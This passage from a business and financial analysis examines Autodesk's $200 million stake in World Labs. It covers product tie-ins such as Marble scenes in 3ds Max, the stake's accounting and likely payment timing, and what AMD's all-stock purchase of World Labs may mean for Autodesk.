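Every step the shot needs therefore exists, but the artist has to move files from one program to another. This becomes annoying when the director asks for a second platform beyond the archway. The designer goes back to Marble, extends the original scene and exports it again, but the new export includes the deleted bench. The artist has to repeat the edits or cut out the new platform and line it up with the edited station by hand. In a properly integrated product, the model would receive the edited station and generate only the platform.

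### The record since February

| Date | Release or event | Is the other company named? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Autodesk's annual results | Yes, World Labs as an example of a partner |
| July | Splat editing in 3ds Max | Yes, Marble as a source of scenes |
| August | 3D Editor and Canvas in Flow Studio | No known mention of World Labs |
| September | Autodesk University, the company's conference | No known mention of World Labs |
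| 12 November | General release of Atlas | World Labs' home page names Blender but no Autodesk product |

Autodesk and World Labs had apparently released no joint product or research paper by early December 2026. The closest thing to a joint product is that users can open Marble scenes in 3ds Max.

#### Would 3ds Max have opened Marble scenes anyway?

3ds Max could probably have opened files from Marble without the investment. It reads general splat formats, so it can also open scans from other companies' software, and World Labs didn't have to give Autodesk special access. World Labs had also opened Marble to outside developers before the investment became public.

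Other companies have added similar features. 80 Level, a news site for digital artists, reports that the 2026 version of OTOY's renderer, Octane, draws splats and supports Marble. OTOY isn't among World Labs' named investors. Thacker called 3ds Max "the latest CG application" to support splats, which suggests that Autodesk added this support as much to keep up with the industry as to follow a plan with World Labs.

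Still, Autodesk chose Marble as its example when it could have named another splat generator or none. The investment may have influenced that choice, and engineers at the two companies may have helped each other test the import. The feature is useful either way. Dean saw it as part of a wider change in which artists treat an AI-generated world as a starting point. That fits the railway station, where the artists started changing the set as soon as they had it.

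#### Flow Studio

The August update to Flow Studio added features similar to some in World Labs' products. *Autodesk Flow Studio adds 3D Editor and Canvas* (Beier, 2026) describes a 3D editor for assembling scenes and directing the camera, and a 2D workspace where users connect steps for generating images and video. World Labs' Chisel also lets users lay out a scene in 3D, and Atlas follows an exact camera path.

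Flow Studio would be an obvious place to use Atlas. A filmmaker could arrange the station in the 3D editor, draw the camera's path and have Atlas generate the view along it. Autodesk hasn't announced anything like this, and its own programs are not yet closely connected. Thacker says the new link between 3ds Max and Flow Studio, for example, is "literally just a button" that launches the website.

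#### Autodesk University

The companies don't appear to have launched anything together at the September conference, which would have been a good occasion because World Labs had introduced Atlas about two weeks earlier. Autodesk's main AI news there was its own agents, though one of the many sessions may have covered World Labs.

#### The Atlas release

World Labs advertises that developers can use Atlas in "existing tools, including Blender". Blender is a free rival to Autodesk's 3ds Max, though artists may well be able to open Atlas scenes in 3ds Max as files too. 3ds Max costs $255 a month or $2,010 a year, but artists who earn less than $100,000 a year can get it for $330 a year in many countries.

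Blender was a sensible choice for World Labs because Blender's code is open, and an outside company can build an add-on without asking permission. Autodesk had no announced exclusive rights that would have prevented it. Autodesk's software did not come first, despite the company's $200 million investment and nine months as an adviser. AMD completed its purchase of World Labs four days after the Atlas release.

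### Joint research

Research is harder to judge from outside, because the companies could be working together without publishing anything. Autodesk's researchers took several projects to SIGGRAPH, the annual computer graphics conference, in July. Autodesk Research's *Ideas in Motion* (2026) describes one of them, a prototype called StoryArc, which keeps a film's script, storyboards and 3D scenes connected as the story changes. If a writer moves a conversation from a station's waiting room to the platform, the storyboard and the 3D scene should change to match. A model that generates sets from text would be useful here, but there is no sign that World Labs took part.

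The lack of a joint paper after less than ten months is only weak evidence that the collaboration failed, because researchers often need longer than that to choose a problem, train a model and publish the results.

Autodesk's advice could have had an effect sooner, through the design of Atlas. World Labs introduced the model a little more than six months after Autodesk became an adviser, and said it would power future versions of Marble. But World Labs trained Atlas from scratch, so it had probably made many of the main decisions before Autodesk could influence them.

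The best evidence of Autodesk's influence would be a feature that designers need and World Labs' other users mostly don't. For example, Atlas might let a user enter the known width of a door and correct the whole scene to match, or export walls and doors as separate labelled objects. The tools that World Labs released in November suit film and games, where the partnership was supposed to start, but World Labs was already selling layout tools and mesh export for Marble in 2025, before Autodesk invested.

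## The stake: its price, its accounting and AMD's purchase of World Labs

Little about Autodesk's collaboration with World Labs is public, but the accounts Autodesk must file each quarter show some of the money involved. They suggest that Autodesk paid for its shares before it announced the investment. AMD's later purchase set a price for all of World Labs, which allows a rough estimate of what Autodesk's stake became worth.

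### What a minority stake gives its holder

A minority shareholder owns part of a company without controlling it. If Autodesk owned 4% of World Labs, it could expect about 4% of the proceeds from a sale and would probably have about 4% of the votes. It could not appoint the chief executive, order a feature for Revit, or stop a sale that most of the other shareholders wanted.

Investors in startups usually negotiate further rights by contract. They may get regular financial reports, a seat on the board, or the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to maintain their percentage. They often accept obligations too, such as a "drag-along" clause, which lets the holders of a majority make everyone else join a sale. Neither Autodesk nor World Labs has published the contract, so outsiders don't know which of these terms applied.

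Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, since they don't trade on a stock exchange. Autodesk notes in its annual report that it generally faces restrictions on selling or transferring its stakes in private companies. It also warns that the technologies these companies are working on "may never materialize", in which case it could lose its entire investment.

### How large was the investment?

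Autodesk's $200 million investment was larger than all of its stakes in private companies combined at the end of October 2025, but it was fairly modest relative to the company's whole budget.

| Compared with | Amount | $200 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic investments in the two fiscal years to January 2025 | $49 million | 408% |
| All stakes in private companies, 31 October 2025 | $156 million | 128% |
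| Research and development, quarter to July 2026 | $464 million | 43% |
| Share buybacks, year to January 2026 | $1,402 million | 14% |
| Research and development, year to January 2026 | $1,643 million | 12% |

At the rate of the July quarter, Autodesk spends $200 million on its own research and development in about 40 days. Had it spent the money on buybacks instead, at the average price it paid that year, it would have retired roughly 0.7 million of its 212 million shares, or about 0.3%. Autodesk spent far more on MaintainX, a company with an established product, and borrowed $1 billion in August 2026 to complete that purchase, according to its filing for the July quarter.

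Autodesk could afford to lose the whole $200 million. A complete write-off would have hurt one quarter's profit but would not have forced the company to cut research or stop buying back shares.

### How Autodesk values shares that nobody trades

Anyone who owns shares in a listed company can look up the price. Private companies have no such price, so US accounting rules allow Autodesk to use what they call the measurement alternative. Autodesk records the shares at what it paid and then leaves the figure alone unless something specific happens:

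value in the accounts = cost − impairments ± visible price changes

Autodesk records an impairment, or write-down, when it judges that a stake's value has fallen below the recorded figure. A visible price change occurs when someone buys identical or similar shares in the same company in an orderly transaction, not a forced one such as a bankrupt investor's sale.

Suppose Autodesk had bought 20 million World Labs shares at $10 each. If World Labs then doubled its number of customers, Autodesk would still record the stake at $200 million. If a new investor later paid $12 for similar shares, Autodesk would raise the figure to $240 million and report a $40 million gain, although it had received no cash.

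Deciding whether shares are "similar" takes judgement. The new investor's shares might give it the right to get its money back before anyone else. Part of the $12 would then pay for that right, and Autodesk's own shares might be worth only $11. Autodesk says its managers consider such differences when deciding whether a transaction is a fair comparison.

The rule can make a portfolio look worse than it is, because a failing startup leads to a write-down while a healthy one that doesn't need to raise money may lead to no change. By January 2026, Autodesk had recorded a total of $29 million in upward adjustments to its private stakes and $140 million in downward ones. Even allowing for the bias, these totals don't suggest that Autodesk was particularly good at picking startups.

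Autodesk could not have used the measurement alternative if it had "significant influence" over World Labs, which accountants normally presume when an investor has at least 20% of the votes. It would have had to use the equity method and record its share of World Labs' profits or losses every quarter. Judging from the figures, Autodesk appears to have counted World Labs among the stakes it holds under the measurement alternative. If so, it had concluded that advising the startup on its research did not give it significant influence.

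### When did Autodesk pay?

Autodesk announced the investment on 18 February 2026, less than three weeks into a new fiscal year. But its accounts show about $207 million in purchases of this kind in the previous quarter and hardly any in the quarter of the announcement.

| Period | Purchases | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments | Private stakes at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $22 million | None | $8 million | $168 million |
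| February to October 2025 | About $9 million | None | $15 million | $156 million |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | About $207 million | None | $3 million | $346 million |
| February to April 2026 | $5 million | $60 million | $1 million | $406 million |
| May to July 2026 | $5 million | None | $14 million | $392 million |

Two of the purchase figures are estimates. In its filing for October 2025, Autodesk still combined these purchases with other small items, for a net cost of $9 million over nine months. The annual report gives $216 million for the full year, which leaves about $207 million for the last three months. The rows don't add up exactly, probably because Autodesk also sold some stakes and its strategic investments include some loans as well as shares.

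The date is a strong inference, but still an inference, because Autodesk doesn't name World Labs beside any of these figures. For it to be wrong, Autodesk would have to have spent about $200 million on other startups between November and January, and paid for World Labs in some way that didn't show up in its purchases over the next six months, which came to only $10 million. The earlier money would also have had to go to at least two other companies, since an Autodesk spokesman called World Labs the company's largest ever investment in a startup.

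Startups often collect a large round in stages and announce it when the last investors have signed, so a gap between payment and announcement is not suspicious. World Labs may have waited to announce its round until it reached $1 billion.

The earlier date means that Autodesk had less than 12 weeks of general use to judge Marble by when it paid, since Marble opened to everyone on 12 November 2025. The roughly $3 billion of cash and securities that Autodesk held at the end of January was probably what remained after the investment. Autodesk also announced about 1,000 job cuts on 22 January, within the period when it could have paid. The accounts cannot show whether it paid World Labs before or after it told those employees.

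### The $60 million gain in early 2026

Between February and April, Autodesk raised the value of its stakes in private companies by $60 million. It had recorded no upward adjustment in the previous three fiscal years, and this one made up about a tenth of the quarter's pre-tax profit. The increase may be connected to World Labs' funding round, which became public in the same quarter.

Autodesk did not say which company or companies the gain came from. Assuming World Labs accounted for $200 million of the total, Autodesk had about $146 million in other private stakes, and a successful funding round at one of those companies could have produced the gain. There is also reason to doubt that the gain came from World Labs, because investors in the same round usually pay the same price. If Autodesk paid what Nvidia and Fidelity paid, their purchases would give it no reason to revalue its own shares.

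World Labs could explain the full $60 million only if someone had paid 30% more than Autodesk for similar shares. This could have happened if Autodesk had bought early at a discount, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### AMD's agreement and the closing

AMD signed a definitive agreement to buy World Labs on 28 September 2026. The deal valued the startup at about $8.2 billion, and AMD would pay entirely in its own shares, according to Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026). AMD had already invested in both of World Labs' large funding rounds.

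*AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (McCallion, 2026) reported that the companies expected to close the deal by the end of the year. It took only seven weeks, and AMD announced on 16 November that the purchase was complete. Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover* still put the price at around $8.2 billion.

Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting directly to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Such a senior position for the founder of a startup less than three years old suggests that AMD wanted Li and her researchers at least as much as it wanted Marble or Atlas.

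AMD said it aimed to develop hardware, software and systems around the needs of new AI models (Gibson, 2026, *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*). In a statement quoted by EconoTimes, Su described this as a need to "optimize compute platforms and models together".

A chip takes years to design, so AMD's engineers have to guess what kind of AI will run on it. Most chatbot users don't mind a short delay, but World Labs' real-time model has to finish a picture about every 67 milliseconds while keeping earlier ones in memory. Researchers already planning the next such model can tell the engineers whether it will need more memory or faster arithmetic.

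AMD also trails Nvidia. Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, expected the purchase to add spatial AI to AMD's software and computing products and to narrow Nvidia's lead "a little". That seems about right, because one research laboratory cannot by itself persuade customers to switch chips.

### What Autodesk's shares may have been worth

The calculation below relies on the unconfirmed valuation of about $5 billion from before the February announcement, so it is only an illustration.

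The result depends on whether the $5 billion included the new money. A company worth $5 billion that receives another $1 billion in cash is worth $6 billion afterwards. Investors call the lower figure the pre-money valuation and the higher one the post-money valuation. An investor's percentage depends on the post-money figure, which gives

value at sale = $200 million × (sale price ÷ post-money valuation)

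| If the reported $5 billion | Post-money valuation | Autodesk's share | Worth at $8.2 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included the new $1 billion | $5 billion | 4.0% | $328 million | $128 million (64%) |
| Did not include it | $6 billion | 3.3% | $273 million | $73 million (37%) |

Autodesk would have broken even at a post-money valuation of $8.2 billion, far above the reported figure. It therefore probably made a profit on paper, and did so within about a year of paying. Several things could still move the result a long way:

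- World Labs may have issued more shares after the round, for instance to new employees or to the owners of SceniX, which it bought in July. If the number of shares grew by 5%, Autodesk's $328 million would shrink to about $312 million.
- AMD's $8.2 billion may include awards meant to keep World Labs' researchers from leaving. If these came to $1 billion, the shareholders would divide only $7.2 billion, and a 4% share would be worth $288 million.
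- AMD already owned some of World Labs. If the $8.2 billion covers only the shares it had to buy from others, the whole company was worth slightly more, and so was Autodesk's part.
- AMD paid in shares. If the agreement fixed their number in September, the value of the payment has moved with AMD's share price ever since. A 20% fall would turn $328 million into $262 million. Autodesk would be back to its original $200 million after a fall of 39%, or 27% if it started with $273 million.

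Preference rights are harder to express as a single number. Startup investors usually receive preferred shares, which let them choose at a sale between getting their money back and taking their percentage of the price. At $8.2 billion, Autodesk would choose the percentage. If AMD had paid only $3 billion, a 4% share would have been worth $120 million, and Autodesk would have chosen to get its $200 million back.

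Some preferred shares allow the holder to take back its investment and also share in what remains. If every investor in World Labs had this right, they would first take back the roughly $1.23 billion they had put in. Autodesk would get its $200 million and then 4% of the remaining $6.97 billion, or about $479 million in total. Such generous terms are unusual for a startup that investors are competing to fund, so this outcome is unlikely.

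None of these amounts would change Autodesk's finances much. A gain of $73 million to $128 million equals about three to six days of its revenue.

### Where a gain would show up

Autodesk published its results for the quarter to 31 October on 24 November (Autodesk, 2026). AMD had completed its purchase of World Labs eight days earlier, but that was already in Autodesk's next quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027, so any gain from exchanging World Labs shares for AMD shares belongs in that quarter's accounts. If Autodesk keeps to last year's calendar, it will publish those accounts in late February or early March.

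AMD agreed to buy World Labs during the October quarter, but the deal could still have collapsed before 16 November. It isn't clear whether Autodesk raised the value of its World Labs shares at the time of the agreement anyway.

Once Autodesk holds AMD shares, the measurement alternative no longer applies, because AMD's shares have a public market price. Autodesk would have to include changes in their value in its quarterly profit for as long as it held them. On a holding of $328 million, a 10% fall in AMD's share price would mean a loss of about $33 million.

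With about 209 million Autodesk shares outstanding, a gain of $128 million would add about 61 cents a share before tax to the official earnings in the January results. Autodesk earned $2.33 a share in the July quarter, so the effect could be large. The gain would not affect the adjusted profit that Autodesk also reports, which excludes gains and losses on strategic investments because they have little to do with the software business's performance.

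### From World Labs to AMD

Shareholders in an all-stock purchase normally exchange their shares for shares in the buyer. Autodesk has therefore probably become a very small shareholder in AMD, although neither company appears to have announced this. Nvidia had also invested in World Labs, so it has presumably received shares in AMD, one of its main rivals.

AMD shares are safer than shares in a startup, and Autodesk can sell them on any trading day unless the agreement requires it to wait. At the July quarter's rate of spending, $328 million would pay for about 65 days of Autodesk's research and development.

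But the exchange removes most of what made the investment strategic. In February, Autodesk owned a few percent of a laboratory whose success depended on 3D models. AMD sells processors for data centres, personal computers, games machines and industrial equipment, so its shares would barely gain value if Atlas became the standard way to record progress on building sites, whereas World Labs' shares would have gained a lot. Autodesk would benefit only by using Atlas in its products, which it could do without owning any shares.

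### The adviser role under AMD

AMD and Autodesk have apparently not said publicly whether Autodesk is still an adviser. EconoTimes's report on the completed purchase doesn't mention Autodesk.

The advisory role may have survived the purchase. When a company changes owners, its contracts usually remain in force unless a clause ends them. If Autodesk and World Labs signed a separate advisory agreement, Autodesk's researchers may still be meeting the same people. If the role depended on Autodesk being a shareholder, it may have ended on 16 November.

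Either way, the adviser now has less access to the person in charge. Before the purchase, Li could decide what World Labs worked on, subject to its board. She now has duties across AMD and a superior with other priorities. An Autodesk researcher might once have got a project started by persuading Li that Atlas should export walls as labelled objects, but now someone may also have to explain how the project helps AMD sell chips.

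### What a chipmaker's ownership could change

AMD is probably a better owner of World Labs for Autodesk than a rival CAD company would have been. AMD doesn't sell CAD software, so it has no reason to keep Atlas from Autodesk's customers. If Dassault Systèmes had bought World Labs, it might well have reserved the best features for its own CATIA and SolidWorks.

AMD could also help make Atlas small enough to run on an architect's own computer. Anyone using World Labs' real-time model to explore a hospital ward has to send pictures of the ward to someone else's data centre, which some hospitals won't allow. If the model ran locally, the pictures would never have to leave the office. AMD makes desktop processors and has a commercial interest in giving people reasons to buy more powerful ones, but it has not announced a version of Atlas that would run on them.

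AMD's purchase of World Labs is likely to cause trouble for Autodesk because many designers and artists use Nvidia graphics cards. World Labs ran its RTFM research model on an Nvidia chip, but AMD has much less reason to make future models fast on its rival's hardware. Autodesk would find it awkward to build a feature into Maya or Revit that worked well for some subscribers and slowly for others. Siemens and Dassault avoid this problem because they chose Nvidia as their partner.

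AMD's purchase may also change the researchers' priorities. As an independent company, World Labs eventually had to earn money from its models, which gave it a reason to listen to customers who wanted accurate dimensions or better export tools. AMD earns its money from chips, so it may be satisfied if the researchers learn what future hardware needs, even if Marble never becomes useful to engineers.

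AMD might even give the models away. A chipmaker can profit from free AI models, because users need chips to run them. This would be good for Autodesk's customers, and Autodesk could adapt the models to its own software without asking anyone. But Dassault, Siemens and the volunteers who develop Blender could do the same without having invested $200 million.
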